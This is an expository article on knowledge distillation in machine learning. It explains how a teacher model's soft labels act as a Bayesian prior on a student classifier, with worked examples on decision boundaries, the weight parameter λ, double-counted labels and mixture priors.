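# Teacher Models as Bayesian Priors: What a Student Can Learn About a Decision Boundary Beyond Its Training Sample

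## Decision boundaries, priors and teacher models

A teacher model is a trained model whose outputs serve as training targets for another model, the student. This technique is called knowledge distillation, and engineers mostly use it to get the performance of a large model from a small, cheap one. Students often do better on new data than models of the same design trained on the same examples without a teacher, so the teacher must provide information that the examples alone do not. In Bayesian statistics, such information can be expressed as a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses that a learner starts from before seeing any data. How closely a teacher resembles a prior depends on what the training examples leave undetermined.

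### Three points and two lines

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "not spam" for an email. When the input is a list of numbers, it can be pictured as a point in space, and the decision boundary is the surface where the assigned class changes. The learner (the procedure that produces the classifier) works only from a training sample, a finite set of inputs labeled with their correct classes.

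In a sample of three points with features x₁ and x₂, (0, 0) and (1, 0) are negative and (0, 2) is positive. The horizontal line x₂ = 1 separates the classes, with the positive class above it. The sloping line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 also separates them, since x₁ + 2x₂ equals 0 and 1 at the negative points and 4 at the positive one. Both lines classify all three points correctly, but they disagree at (3, 0). The horizontal line classifies that point as negative because its x₂ value, 0, is less than 1, while the sloping line classifies it as positive because 3 + 2·0 is greater than 2.

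The lines cross at (0, 1), and to the right of the crossing the vertical gap between them is x₁/2. They hardly differ close to the sample. More examples from the same neighbourhood would help only slowly, because the lines classify a new point differently only if it falls in the narrow wedge between them.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that no learner can generalize beyond its sample without some preference of its own. A learner with no preference keeps every labelling of the input space that agrees with the sample. For any unseen point, half of these labellings make it positive and half make it negative, so the learner can classify only the points already in the sample. Mitchell called the necessary preference bias, and defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, in a passage that Gordon and desJardins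 quote in their 1995 survey. The usual term now is inductive bias, which does not imply unfairness or error.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general form of the "half and half" count. With n possible inputs, k classes and m inputs in the sample, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the sample, and they divide evenly among the k classes at every input outside it. Suppose the possible inputs in the three-point example form a grid, with integer x₁ from 0 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 2. Nine of the twelve grid points have no label, so 2⁹ = 512 labellings fit the sample, and 256 of them make (3, 0) positive.

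Considering only tidy labellings, instead of all 512, does not decide between the two lines, because both are tidy. Insisting on a small family of hypotheses does not help either, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with a function on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. The function returns 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives 0 at 0. The cubic x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits equally well and gives 9 at 0. The cubic can't be ruled out for coming from a family of 130,321 functions, while f(x) = x comes from a family of only 361, because it also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². That family looks contrived, but that judgement is itself an inductive bias.

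### What the no-free-lunch theorem does and does not establish

The best-known formal version of this point is David Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), which compares algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training sample. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms A and B, A does better than B on as many possible target functions as B does better than A. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states that, averaged over every possible two-class problem, every learner is right on 50% of unseen examples. Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the sample and choosing the algorithm that predicts it best. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the algorithm that predicts the held-back part worst does equally well.

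The no-free-lunch theorems do not establish that all learning algorithms are equally justified, although some readers have drawn that conclusion. The theorems average over every possible target with equal weight. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) follow earlier critics in pointing out that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next label remains a coin toss however many examples have been seen. The result also depends on how mistakes are scored. It holds when an answer is simply right or wrong, but Wolpert noted in 1995 that under other measures, such as squared error, some algorithms have an advantage from the start.

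Real data are also far from random. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of standard image datasets far more than random labels could be compressed, which almost certainly rules out the uniform assumption for those datasets. They conclude that a flexible learner biased toward simple patterns can do well on a wide range of real problems. Wolpert accepts part of this. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he describes the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. But he adds that anyone who observes that the world is non-uniform also needs a reason to think its particular non-uniformity suits the algorithm they are using.

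A weaker claim still holds, and it is probably the useful one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that for any algorithm that takes in only data, there is some situation where it does badly and another such algorithm does well. This does not apply to many standard methods, which take in both data and an explicit set of assumptions and can be judged by how well they perform given those assumptions. Past experience is the obvious source of such assumptions, but learning from it also requires some bias about how problems resemble one another. Ebtekar and colleagues show, by applying the same counting argument one level up, that without such a bias any number of solved problems leaves the next one entirely open. This matters for teachers because they are themselves products of training.

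### A prior as the deciding vote

A hard inductive bias excludes some hypotheses, as when a learner considers only straight lines. A soft bias allows them all but favours some over others, even among those that fit the sample equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a learner that may use polynomials of very high order, but with a penalty that increases with the order of each term. This learner fits a straight line to points that lie along one, and can still fit a curve when the data require it. In the three-point example, the hard bias towards straight lines does not resolve the disagreement at (3, 0), so only a soft bias can.

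A Bayesian prior is a soft bias in the form of probabilities. Write h for a hypothesis and D for the training sample. Bayes' rule is then

P(h | D) = P(D | h) · P(h) / P(D).

P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. P(D | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the observed labels if the hypothesis is true. P(h | D), the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis given the sample. Dividing by P(D) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

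Suppose the horizontal and sloping lines are the only candidates, and each recorded label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Someone who doubts that x₁ is related to the class gives the horizontal line a prior of 0.8 and the sloping line 0.2. Both lines agree with all three labels, so each has a likelihood of 0.9³, or 0.729. Because the likelihoods are equal, the posterior probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2. The Bayesian prediction for (3, 0) is therefore "negative", solely because the prior favors the horizontal line.

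The fourth example is the point (3, 0), labelled "positive". It multiplies the horizontal line's likelihood by 0.1 and the sloping line's by 0.9. Multiplying the likelihoods by the priors gives a ratio of 0.08 to 0.18, so the sloping line's posterior is about 0.69. This single example outweighs a four-to-one prior because the two lines classify the point differently.

Not every prior helps predict labels outside the sample. A uniform prior over the 512 grid labellings that fit the sample leaves the probability of "positive" at (3, 0) at one half, which is the Bayesian version of the no-free-lunch result. There is also some dispute about what a prior is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish a subjective reading, where the prior represents somebody's actual beliefs, from a pragmatic one, where the user picks it partly for convenience or for protection against bad cases. They report that most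 practitioners take the pragmatic view. On either reading, the user has to supply the prior, and without one the Bayesian answer is undefined.

### How a student learns from a teacher

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and standard form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Its motivation was close to the problem of the two lines. Developers train models to fit the training data, but they want good performance on new data. Training for that directly would require "information about the correct way to generalize", which is normally unavailable. A large model that already generalizes well can provide it.

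A teacher passes information to a student through class probabilities. An ordinary training example has a hard label, which is a single class name. A teacher can instead provide a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture whose hard label is "cat", to which the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. Unlike the hard label, the soft label shows that this particular cat looks rather like a fox.

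Neural networks usually arrive at such probabilities in two steps. The network first computes a score zₖ for each class k, and the softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The constant τ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution. If the cat probabilities above were computed at τ = 1, then τ = 2 changes them to roughly 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08. The order stays the same, but the unlikely classes weigh more in training. This is useful because a confident teacher may give the wrong classes probabilities of one in a million or less, and differences between such small numbers would otherwise have almost no effect on the student.

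The student's training then minimizes a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from their targets. In the form that Fang and colleagues give, the loss on one example is

loss = CE(true label, student) + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student).

CE is the cross-entropy, which for a hard label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the true class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ p(k) log(p(k)/q(k)), where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. λ sets the teacher's weight. When λ = 0, the teacher has no effect and the result is an independent student, a model with the same architecture as the distilled student that learns from the same sample without a teacher. This is the natural control in any experiment on distillation.

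Suppose one student matches the teacher's probabilities for the cat picture exactly, and another swaps fox and dog, giving 0.06 to fox and 0.20 to dog. Both give "cat" 0.72, so the cross-entropy with the true label is 0.33 for each. With the temperature at 1, the divergence in the second term is 0 for the first student and about 0.17 for the second. The teacher's term therefore acts as an inductive bias, because it ranks two students that fit the label equally well.

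Hinton and colleagues used a slightly different method. They applied a high temperature to both teacher and student in the teacher's term and a temperature of 1 in the true-label term. They generally got the best results when they gave the true labels much less weight than the teacher. In one test, they trained ten speech-recognition networks on the same data, then used their averaged predictions to teach a single network the same size as each of them. A student trained without the teacher classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten networks together and 60.8% for the distilled student. The gain in the final transcripts was smaller, with the share of wrong words falling from 10.9% to 10.7%. Still, the distilled student gained most of the teacher's advantage in classification with one tenth of its size and no new recordings.

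### Invariance and shift

A classifier f is invariant to a change g if applying g to an input never changes the classification, so that f(g(x)) = f(x) for every input x. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of a pedestrian in a camera image, who should still be classified as a pedestrian after moving to another part of the picture or when it starts to snow. In the three-point example, changing x₁ never changes the classification if the boundary is the horizontal line, but it can if the boundary is the sloping line.

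Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and three colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of a company that develops recognition software for its own cameras and then wants to sell it for other makes. Covariate shift is the special case where the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a model trained on images of dogs sitting on grass and then given an image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the correct label is still "dog".

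Storkey notes that covariate shift does no harm to a classifier that is correct everywhere. The risk comes from whatever the sample left undetermined. In the example, all three training points have an x₁ of 0 or 1, where the lines nearly coincide. If the inputs in use cluster around x₁ = 3, the lines disagree about every point with x₂ between −0.5 and 1, so the choice between them, which hardly mattered near the sample, now determines a large share of the answers.

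A teacher could make that choice. If it had learned from other data that x₁ is irrelevant, it would push its student towards the horizontal line, much as the 0.8 prior did, and soft labels at a few points may be enough. Fang and colleagues take this resemblance to a prior literally and derive the distillation loss from Bayes' rule. In *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) test experimentally whether preferences that come from a teacher's architecture appear in students with different architectures. But a prior covers every hypothesis before the sample arrives, whereas a teacher gives answers only at the inputs it is shown and has often learned from the same sample as its student. These differences leave open in what sense a teacher can act as a prior.

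## The teacher as a Bayesian prior

Under certain assumptions, a teacher is exactly a prior. *Bayesian Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a prior over the student's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for which Bayes' rule yields the ordinary distillation loss. A student that minimizes this loss then has the most probable parameters, given the teacher's answers and the labels. Some of these assumptions fail in common uses of distillation, and how much this matters depends on what the user wants from the student.

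### From Bayes' rule to the distillation loss

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood and a prior. The likelihood for a classifier is standard. Let x₁ to xₙ be the training inputs, and let qᵢ(θ) be the list of class probabilities that a student with parameters θ gives for xᵢ. The model treats the label of xᵢ as one draw from this list, which is a multinomial distribution with a single trial. The likelihood of all the labels is the product of the probabilities that the student gives to the recorded classes, and its negative logarithm is the sum of the cross-entropies between the true labels and the student's probabilities.

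A prior over parameters is harder to write down. Someone who thinks highly of a teacher does not thereby know which parameters would suit a student. The teacher's own parameters may be secret, and those of a large teacher do not correspond one to one with those of a small student. But both models answer in the same form, with K probabilities that add up to one. Fang and colleagues therefore begin with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such lists. If the teacher's answer is p, the density at a student prediction q is

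f(q; p) = Πₖ qₖ^(λpₖ) / B.

Πₖ is a product over the classes, and B is the constant that makes the total probability one. The density peaks at q = p, and a larger λ makes the peak sharper.

The next step carries this over to the parameters. Each θ fixes a prediction at every training input, so the teacher-informed prior rates θ by the product of the densities there:

π(θ) ∝ Πᵢ f(qᵢ(θ); pᵢ).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Parameters have a high prior density if their predictions on the training inputs are close to the teacher's.

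Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, up to a constant. Taking the negative logarithm turns the products into sums:

−log P(θ | D) = Σᵢ [CE(labelᵢ, qᵢ) − λ Σₖ pᵢₖ log qᵢₖ] + constant.

The second term in the brackets is λ times the cross-entropy between teacher and student. That cross-entropy equals KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ) plus the entropy of the teacher's answer, −Σₖ pᵢₖ log pᵢₖ. Since the entropy does not depend on θ, we can move it into the constant, which leaves the distillation loss, CE + λ · KL, in the brackets. Ordinary distillation is therefore a search for the parameters with the highest posterior density, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

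Other training methods have a similar interpretation. Weight decay, a penalty engineers often add on the squares of a network's parameters, is the negative logarithm of a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) remark in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* that most such penalties amount to setting a prior. The prior gives each hypothesis a density proportional to exp(−penalty). In *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) apply this to distillation with a prior density proportional to exp(−β · mismatch). The mismatch can be almost any measure of the distance between teacher and student, including the distance between their internal features.

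It is therefore unsurprising that the distillation loss corresponds to some prior. The Dirichlet version is more informative than the general recipe because it gives λ a unit.

### A teacher worth three labels

The unit of λ is one label. For the cat picture, the teacher's probabilities are 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. With λ = 3, the exponents in the Dirichlet density are 2.16, 0.60, 0.18 and 0.06, which add up to 3. The recorded label, "cat", multiplies the density by the student's probability for cat, which raises the first exponent to 3.16 and the sum to 4.

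A product of this kind is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the exponents. The best prediction is therefore 0.79 for cat, 0.15 for fox, 0.045 for dog and 0.015 for rabbit. In general it is

q = (label + λ · teacher) / (1 + λ),

where "label" is a list with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The teacher has the same effect as three more labels on the picture, divided among the classes in fractions.

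This makes λ a measure of trust in the teacher. At λ = 0, the Dirichlet density is flat, and the best prediction gives "cat" a probability of 1. At λ = 1, the teacher and the label count equally, and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.86. Fang and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, the density concentrates entirely on the teacher's answer.

The choice of λ matters most when the teacher's most probable class differs from the recorded label. If the label for this picture were "fox", λ = 3 would give 0.54 for cat and 0.40 for fox, so cat would still be more probable despite the label. The same is true for any λ above 1/(0.72 − 0.20), or about 1.9.

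These figures assume that the student's prediction for each picture can be set separately. A real student uses the same parameters for every picture, so it can only approximate all the separate optima. In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), who had already proposed a Dirichlet prior for each prediction, see an advantage in sharing parameters. If two almost identical pictures have different labels, the separate optima are unaffected by the conflict, but in a network with shared parameters each label influences both predictions.

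Temperature affects whether the teacher's fractional labels can simply be added to the real ones. Zhang and Sabuncu raise the temperature of the teacher but not of the student, so the labels still add exactly. At τ = 2, the teacher's probability for cat falls to about 0.50, so three fractional labels and one real label give cat about 0.63. Hinton and colleagues also soften the student's predictions, but only in the teacher's term. That term is still the negative logarithm of a prior, but the prior now applies to softened predictions, so the fractional labels no longer simply add to the real ones.

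At a very high temperature the teacher's answer becomes uniform, and the method reduces to label smoothing, a common technique that mixes every hard label with equal probabilities for all classes. Zhang and Sabuncu compared the two at the same average strength, using teachers with the same architecture as their students. The teachers' priors gave higher accuracy in every experiment, so they do more than discourage overconfidence.

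### A prior made from the training inputs

A user can normally state a prior before collecting any data, but the teacher-informed prior has one factor for each training input, so the user must know the inputs before stating it. The prior may depend on the inputs, provided that it does not depend on the labels, because a classifier's likelihood models the labels given the inputs and not the inputs themselves.

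The teacher's influence on unseen inputs depends on the form of the student. In the three-point example, the prior contains no factor for the unseen point (3, 0). If the student were a lookup table with a separate entry for every grid point, distillation would leave its entry for (3, 0) unchanged. But if the student is restricted to straight boundaries, its predictions at the three training points constrain its prediction at (3, 0).

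The labels also affect predictions on unseen inputs only through the student's form. But some other priors do not have this limitation. For example, a person who believes that x₁ is irrelevant can directly favour functions that ignore x₁ everywhere.

Running the teacher on more inputs narrows the gap. Each unlabelled input adds a factor to the prior but does not change the likelihood. Zhang and Sabuncu's formulation explicitly allows this because it makes no assumption about how many labels an input has. "Prior" describes the teacher best at these inputs, where its output is the only information available.

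The prior also grows with the sample. An ordinary prior stays the same as labels accumulate, so enough evidence can usually overcome it. In distillation with λ = 3, a hundred labels come with three hundred fractional ones, and a million labels come with three million. If pictures like the example are foxes 60% of the time and cats 30% of the time, a student with λ = 3 still settles on about 0.62 for cat and 0.30 for fox, however many such pictures the sample contains.

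The remedy is to shrink λ as the training set grows. Setting λ = m/n, where n is the number of training inputs, makes the teacher count as m labels in total, so the real labels eventually outweigh it. The derivation allows this because it only requires λ to stay constant while the student trains. Choosing λ by cross-validation has a similar effect, because a flawed teacher becomes less useful as the sample grows.

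### Prior or evidence

With λ = 50, the exponents for the cat picture are 36, 10, 3 and 1. Suppose 50 people label the picture, and 36 answer "cat", 10 "fox", 3 "dog" and 1 "rabbit". If their answers count as independent labels, the likelihood of those answers is proportional to the same expression. The teacher's prior therefore gives the same posterior as these 50 additional labels would.

This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the factors together regardless of what they are called. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) gives the familiar case of two batches of data from the same distribution, where using the posterior from the first as the prior for the second is equivalent to analysing both together.

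Statisticians have also long made priors out of data. A "power prior" raises the likelihood of historical data to a chosen power, often to reduce the data's influence. Other methods train a simple model and use it to generate artificial data for the prior. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) place *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors* in this tradition. On this view, the teacher's answers are artificial data and λ sets their weight.

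Calling the teacher a "prior" or "evidence" makes no difference to a user who has one teacher and a fixed λ and only wants the best-fitting student, because both give the same loss and the same minimum. The distinction matters when training must also set λ. An optimizer that can adjust λ can always reduce CE + λ · KL by moving λ towards zero, because the divergence is never negative, and so it would discard the teacher. Treating the teacher's answers as λ extra labels does not prevent this.

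A prior does, because its density has to integrate to one. A sharper prior must have a taller peak, and a student close to the teacher is rewarded for it. Sun and colleagues approximate the effect by adding −(d/2) log β to the loss, where β is the teacher's weight and d is the number of dimensions in the output that the student matches. For a given mismatch, the best weight is then

β = d / (2 · mismatch).

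With d = 4, a mismatch of 0.1 gives a weight of 20 and a mismatch of 0.5 gives a weight of 4. Labels that contradict the teacher pull the student away from it, which increases the mismatch and lowers the weight.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on models that answer questions about images, with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and a student of 1.7 billion. On a set of science questions, learned weights raised accuracy by up to 4.0 percentage points when all examples shared the same weights, and by up to 4.7 when the weights varied by example. The average improvement across six benchmarks was at most 2.0 points. These gains came from a term that appears only when the teacher's factor is a properly normalized distribution.

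### Keeping the whole posterior

The Bayesian reading also affects the results when the user keeps many plausible students instead of one. Fang and colleagues did this in 2024 with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every training step. The noise keeps the parameters from settling at the minimum, so they move through the posterior and spend more time where its density is high. Snapshots saved during training form a collection of students, and disagreement among them indicates uncertainty.

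The Bayesian version of distillation was about as accurate as ordinary distillation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, ordinary distillation reached 84.1% and the Bayesian version 84.2%. The two differed by at most 0.3 percentage points on each of the four datasets.

The measured uncertainty changed much more. When Fang and colleagues added increasing noise to pictures of handwritten digits, both versions became less accurate. Beyond a certain noise level, the ordinary student became more confident in its wrong answers, while the Bayesian version's uncertainty kept rising. This is a practical reason to go beyond the MAP estimate for users who need to know when to distrust the student.

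The usual loss is an average over the n training inputs, while the negative log-posterior is a sum. The 2024 paper equates the two up to an additive constant. This does not affect the MAP estimate, because dividing by n does not move the minimum, but it does affect the posterior's width. The distribution given by exp(−average loss) is the posterior raised to the power 1/n, which is far wider. A sampler that uses the average without correcting for this will overstate the student's uncertainty.

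### Labels that count twice

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood assumes that the teacher's answers and the labels are separate sources of information. Formally, Sun and colleagues assume that the teacher provides no further information about the label once the student's output is known. This is plausible if the teacher learned from other data, but false if it learned from the same labels as the student.

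Suppose the cat picture is mislabeled "fox", and the teacher has memorized this error and gives fox a probability of 0.90. With λ = 3, the teacher adds 2.7 fractional fox labels to the recorded one, so the single error counts almost four times and the best prediction for fox is 0.925. If the teacher had been trained without that label and still gave cat 0.72, the best prediction for fox would be 0.40.

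Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues defend learning a prior from data, since any informative prior reflects earlier experience. They require that the prior not come from the same labelled data that later enters the likelihood. Much ordinary distillation breaks this rule. In the speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, for example, the ten teacher networks and their student learned from the same recordings.

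Empirical Bayes means estimating a prior from the same data being analyzed, and statisticians often accept it as an approximation. In their 2026 review, Fang and colleagues apply the term to self-distillation, where a model learns from its own earlier predictions. They warn that this circular use of labels can repeat early mistakes and reinforce overconfidence.

How much double counting matters depends on the purpose. For plain classification, a user can choose the λ that works best on held-out examples, regardless of how λ is interpreted. Those examples must be new to both the teacher and the student, or the test will favour a teacher that has memorized them.

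Uncertainty estimates are more vulnerable. With λ = 3, the posterior treats each labelled input as if it had four labels, one real and three from the teacher. If the teacher's labels only repeat the real one, the posterior in a large sample will be about half as wide as it should be, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels.

Fang and colleagues (2024) checked their uncertainty estimates by constructing 95% intervals for the student's error on each test image. On CIFAR-100, the intervals covered close to 95% of the errors, averaged over ten repetitions. This is encouraging, but it does not rule out double counting. The error depends on the true label and the predicted probabilities, so a single network with accurate probabilities could pass this test without any posterior over its parameters.

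### From predictions to parameters

Density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it changes when a formula stretches one set of quantities into another. Statisticians therefore normally include a change-of-variables factor when they convert a density over predictions into a density over parameters. The teacher-informed prior has no such factor because Fang and colleagues define it as proportional to the product of the Dirichlet densities.

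For the cat picture, suppose that the student's only parameters are the four scores that softmax converts into probabilities. If the Dirichlet density applies to the probabilities themselves, the posterior peaks at 0.79 for cat, but the posterior average for cat is only 0.52. If the same expression multiplies a flat density over the scores, as in the formula for the teacher-informed prior, the average is 0.79.

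The gap arises because a flat density over the probabilities affects the average like one extra label for each of the four classes, making it (3.16 + 1) / (4 + 4). A flat density over the scores adds no such labels. Both models lead to the same distillation loss, but averaging over their posteriors gives different predictions.

Many parameter settings can produce the same predictions on the training inputs. If these settings extend without limit, the prior's total probability may be infinite. Fang and colleagues prove that this does not happen if the parameters lie in a compact space, which roughly means that they stay within fixed limits.

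A reasonable way to handle both problems is to split the prior into a base density over the parameters and the product of the teacher's factors. The base density might be flat within limits or come from weight decay. The MAP result still holds, with any weight-decay penalty added to the loss. If two sets of parameters give the same outputs on every training input, only the base density can distinguish between them. If their outputs differ at another input, such as (3, 0), the prior's preference there comes from the base density, not the teacher.

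The same issue applies to Sun and colleagues' weighting rule. They normalize the prior as if the student could vary its outputs freely. In a real network, the outputs for different inputs depend on the same parameters, so the exact normalizing constant would be an integral over all the parameters, which is too difficult to compute. Their term is better understood as a useful approximation than as a consequence of Bayes' rule for the whole network.

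### Mixture priors from several teachers

When a student has several teachers, the usual method adds a weighted term to the loss for each one. This has the same effect on the student as a single teacher whose probabilities are the weighted average of theirs. Suppose that, for the cat picture, teacher A gives 0.72 to cat and 0.20 to fox, and teacher B gives the reverse. With equal weights, the average is 0.46 for each class. If λ = 3 and the label is "cat", the student's best prediction for cat is about 0.60.

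Fang and colleagues prove that this method is equivalent to computing a separate posterior for each teacher and combining them by logarithmic opinion pooling, which multiplies the posteriors after raising each to the power of its weight. The weights stay fixed even if one teacher's answers fit the labels much better than another's. Their alternative, published in May 2026, is a mixture prior:

π(θ) ∝ Πᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ f(qᵢ(θ); pᵢₜ).

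Here t numbers the teachers, wᵢₜ is the weight of teacher t at input xᵢ, and Σₜ is a sum over the teachers.

A mixture treats the teachers as alternatives, so labels can change how much weight each teacher gets. In the example, the label "cat" is more probable under teacher A's Dirichlet density than under teacher B's, by 3.16 to 1.60. If the density applies to the predictions themselves, this one label raises teacher A's weight from 0.50 to about 0.66.

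The formula mixes the teachers separately at each input, so a label on one picture does not directly change the teachers' weights on another. Evidence can spread between pictures only through the student's shared parameters. Separate mixing suits teachers with different specialities. If one teacher were better everywhere, the student would learn this faster with a prior that applied a single teacher to the whole sample.

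Fang and colleagues also set the starting weights by entropy, so a teacher with a more confident answer gets more weight at that input. This helps only if more confident answers are also more likely to be right.

They tested the method on simulated data, where the true probabilities are known. One simulation had two classes, three regions, and two teachers, each trained mainly on a different region. The teachers alone were right 66% and 67% of the time. Ordinary distillation from both gave 72% accuracy, the mixture prior with equal weights gave 79%, and the mixture prior with entropy weights gave 83%.

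The advantage was smaller in a simulation with five classes and three specialized teachers, where the mixture with entropy weights scored 87% and ordinary distillation 85%. With equal weights, both methods scored 85%. The mixture did better on some groups of data and worse on others, so its benefit seems to depend on how the teachers' knowledge is divided.

### Priors over weights from pretraining

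Another approach puts earlier knowledge directly into a prior over the network's weights. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues start with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They continue training it briefly and record how the weights move. They then fit a bell-shaped distribution to these records. It is centred on the average of the weights and is wider in directions where the weights can vary without much harm to the original task.

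Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues widen this distribution before using it as the prior for a new task. Extensive pretraining makes it very narrow, which reflects certainty about the best weights for the old task but not for the new one. They choose the widening factor using held-out data from the new task. A larger factor means less trust in the earlier knowledge, the opposite of a larger λ in distillation.

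A weight prior avoids some of the difficulties of a teacher-informed one because it is a density over parameters from the start, does not grow with the new sample, and does not depend on the new task's labels. But it requires access to the pretrained weights and a new network with the same architecture, at least in the part the prior covers, while a teacher-informed prior requires only the teacher's answers.

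In the first results, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported an error rate of 27% for the learned prior with 1,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset. Standard fine-tuning, which uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point, had an error rate of 36%.

Much of this advantage disappeared in a later comparison. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, tuned each method separately and found that standard fine-tuning classified 78–82% of test pictures correctly in the same setting, instead of 64%. Across five datasets with 5 to 300 examples per class, the gain from a learned prior was negligible or negative on two, 1.5 to 3 percentage points on two others, and more than 8 points on one.

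Harvey and colleagues also found that a simpler prior, with the same centre but equal width in every direction, performed about as well as the detailed one. The original code had applied ordinary weight decay on top of the learned prior, and they removed this "double prior". They compared only MAP estimates, so they did not test the further gains that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported from averaging over the posterior. For a single trained network, the pretrained starting point seems to provide most of the benefit on many tasks.

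### Bayesian dark knowledge

In Bayesian dark knowledge, which Anoop Korattikara and colleagues introduced in 2015, the teacher is the result of Bayesian inference rather than its starting point. According to a review by Fang and colleagues, the teacher approximates a posterior prediction by averaging the answers of many networks sampled from a posterior. Running all of these networks on every new input takes a lot of computation, so a single student learns to reproduce their average.

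The teacher's answers already reflect both the prior and the labels, so including the same labels in the student's loss would count them twice. The natural choice is therefore to train the student on the teacher's answers alone, which corresponds to an infinite λ. Those answers are then the target to copy, and any departure from them is an approximation error.

A student that sees only the average of the sampled networks' predictions cannot tell how much the networks disagree. Suppose that half of them give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The average is 0.50, the same as if every network had given 0.50. In the first case more data could resolve the disagreement, while in the second the picture itself may be ambiguous.

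The method also needs a teacher with a posterior to sample from, which most large pretrained models do not have. The teacher-informed prior can come from any model that gives class probabilities. However, *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) proposes using Bayesian teachers to improve the student's performance, not only to reduce the computation needed for Bayesian prediction.

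## Where a teacher's extra information comes from

In *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) compared a teacher to a good Bayesian prior and wrote that a student can learn from it "characteristics about the decision boundary which are not contained in the training sample". But a teacher is usually trained on a sample too, often the same one its student will use. In that case, any information the teacher adds must come from a source other than the sample.

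### What goes into a teacher

W is the true rule, which gives every input its correct class, and D is the student's training sample. Three things determine a trained teacher T: its training sample, which for now is also D; its design A, meaning the architecture, training method and settings that engineers choose; and random noise R, such as the initial parameter values.

The noise has no connection with W. If the engineers chose the design without knowing anything about W, then W can influence the teacher only through the sample, and the data-processing inequality applies. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it, no processing of data, deterministic or random, can increase the data's mutual information with their source. Mutual information, written I, is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the teacher,

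I(T; W) ≤ I(D; W).

A stronger consequence is that I(T; W | D) = 0, where the bar means "given". The teacher T provides no further information about the truth W to a student who already has the sample D.

Engineers usually do know something about W. The noise still contributes nothing, so the general result is

I(T; W | D) ≤ I(A; W | D).

A teacher trained on the student's own sample can add at most what its design reveals.

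Suppose a student finds the horizontal and sloping lines of the three-point example equally probable, and a teacher trained on the same three points answers "negative" at (3, 0). If an engineer picks the teacher's design by tossing a coin, this answer is equally likely whichever line is correct, so both probabilities stay at 0.5. If the engineer knows the subject and picks a design that leads to the correct line nine times out of ten, the probability of the horizontal line rises to 0.9. The student's uncertainty then falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, and the 0.53 bits it gains come from the engineer's knowledge.

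The argument limits what a perfect reasoner could learn from the teacher. A real student does not learn everything it could from its sample, so a teacher can still improve its accuracy when I(T; W | D) is zero.

### Other data and the designer's knowledge

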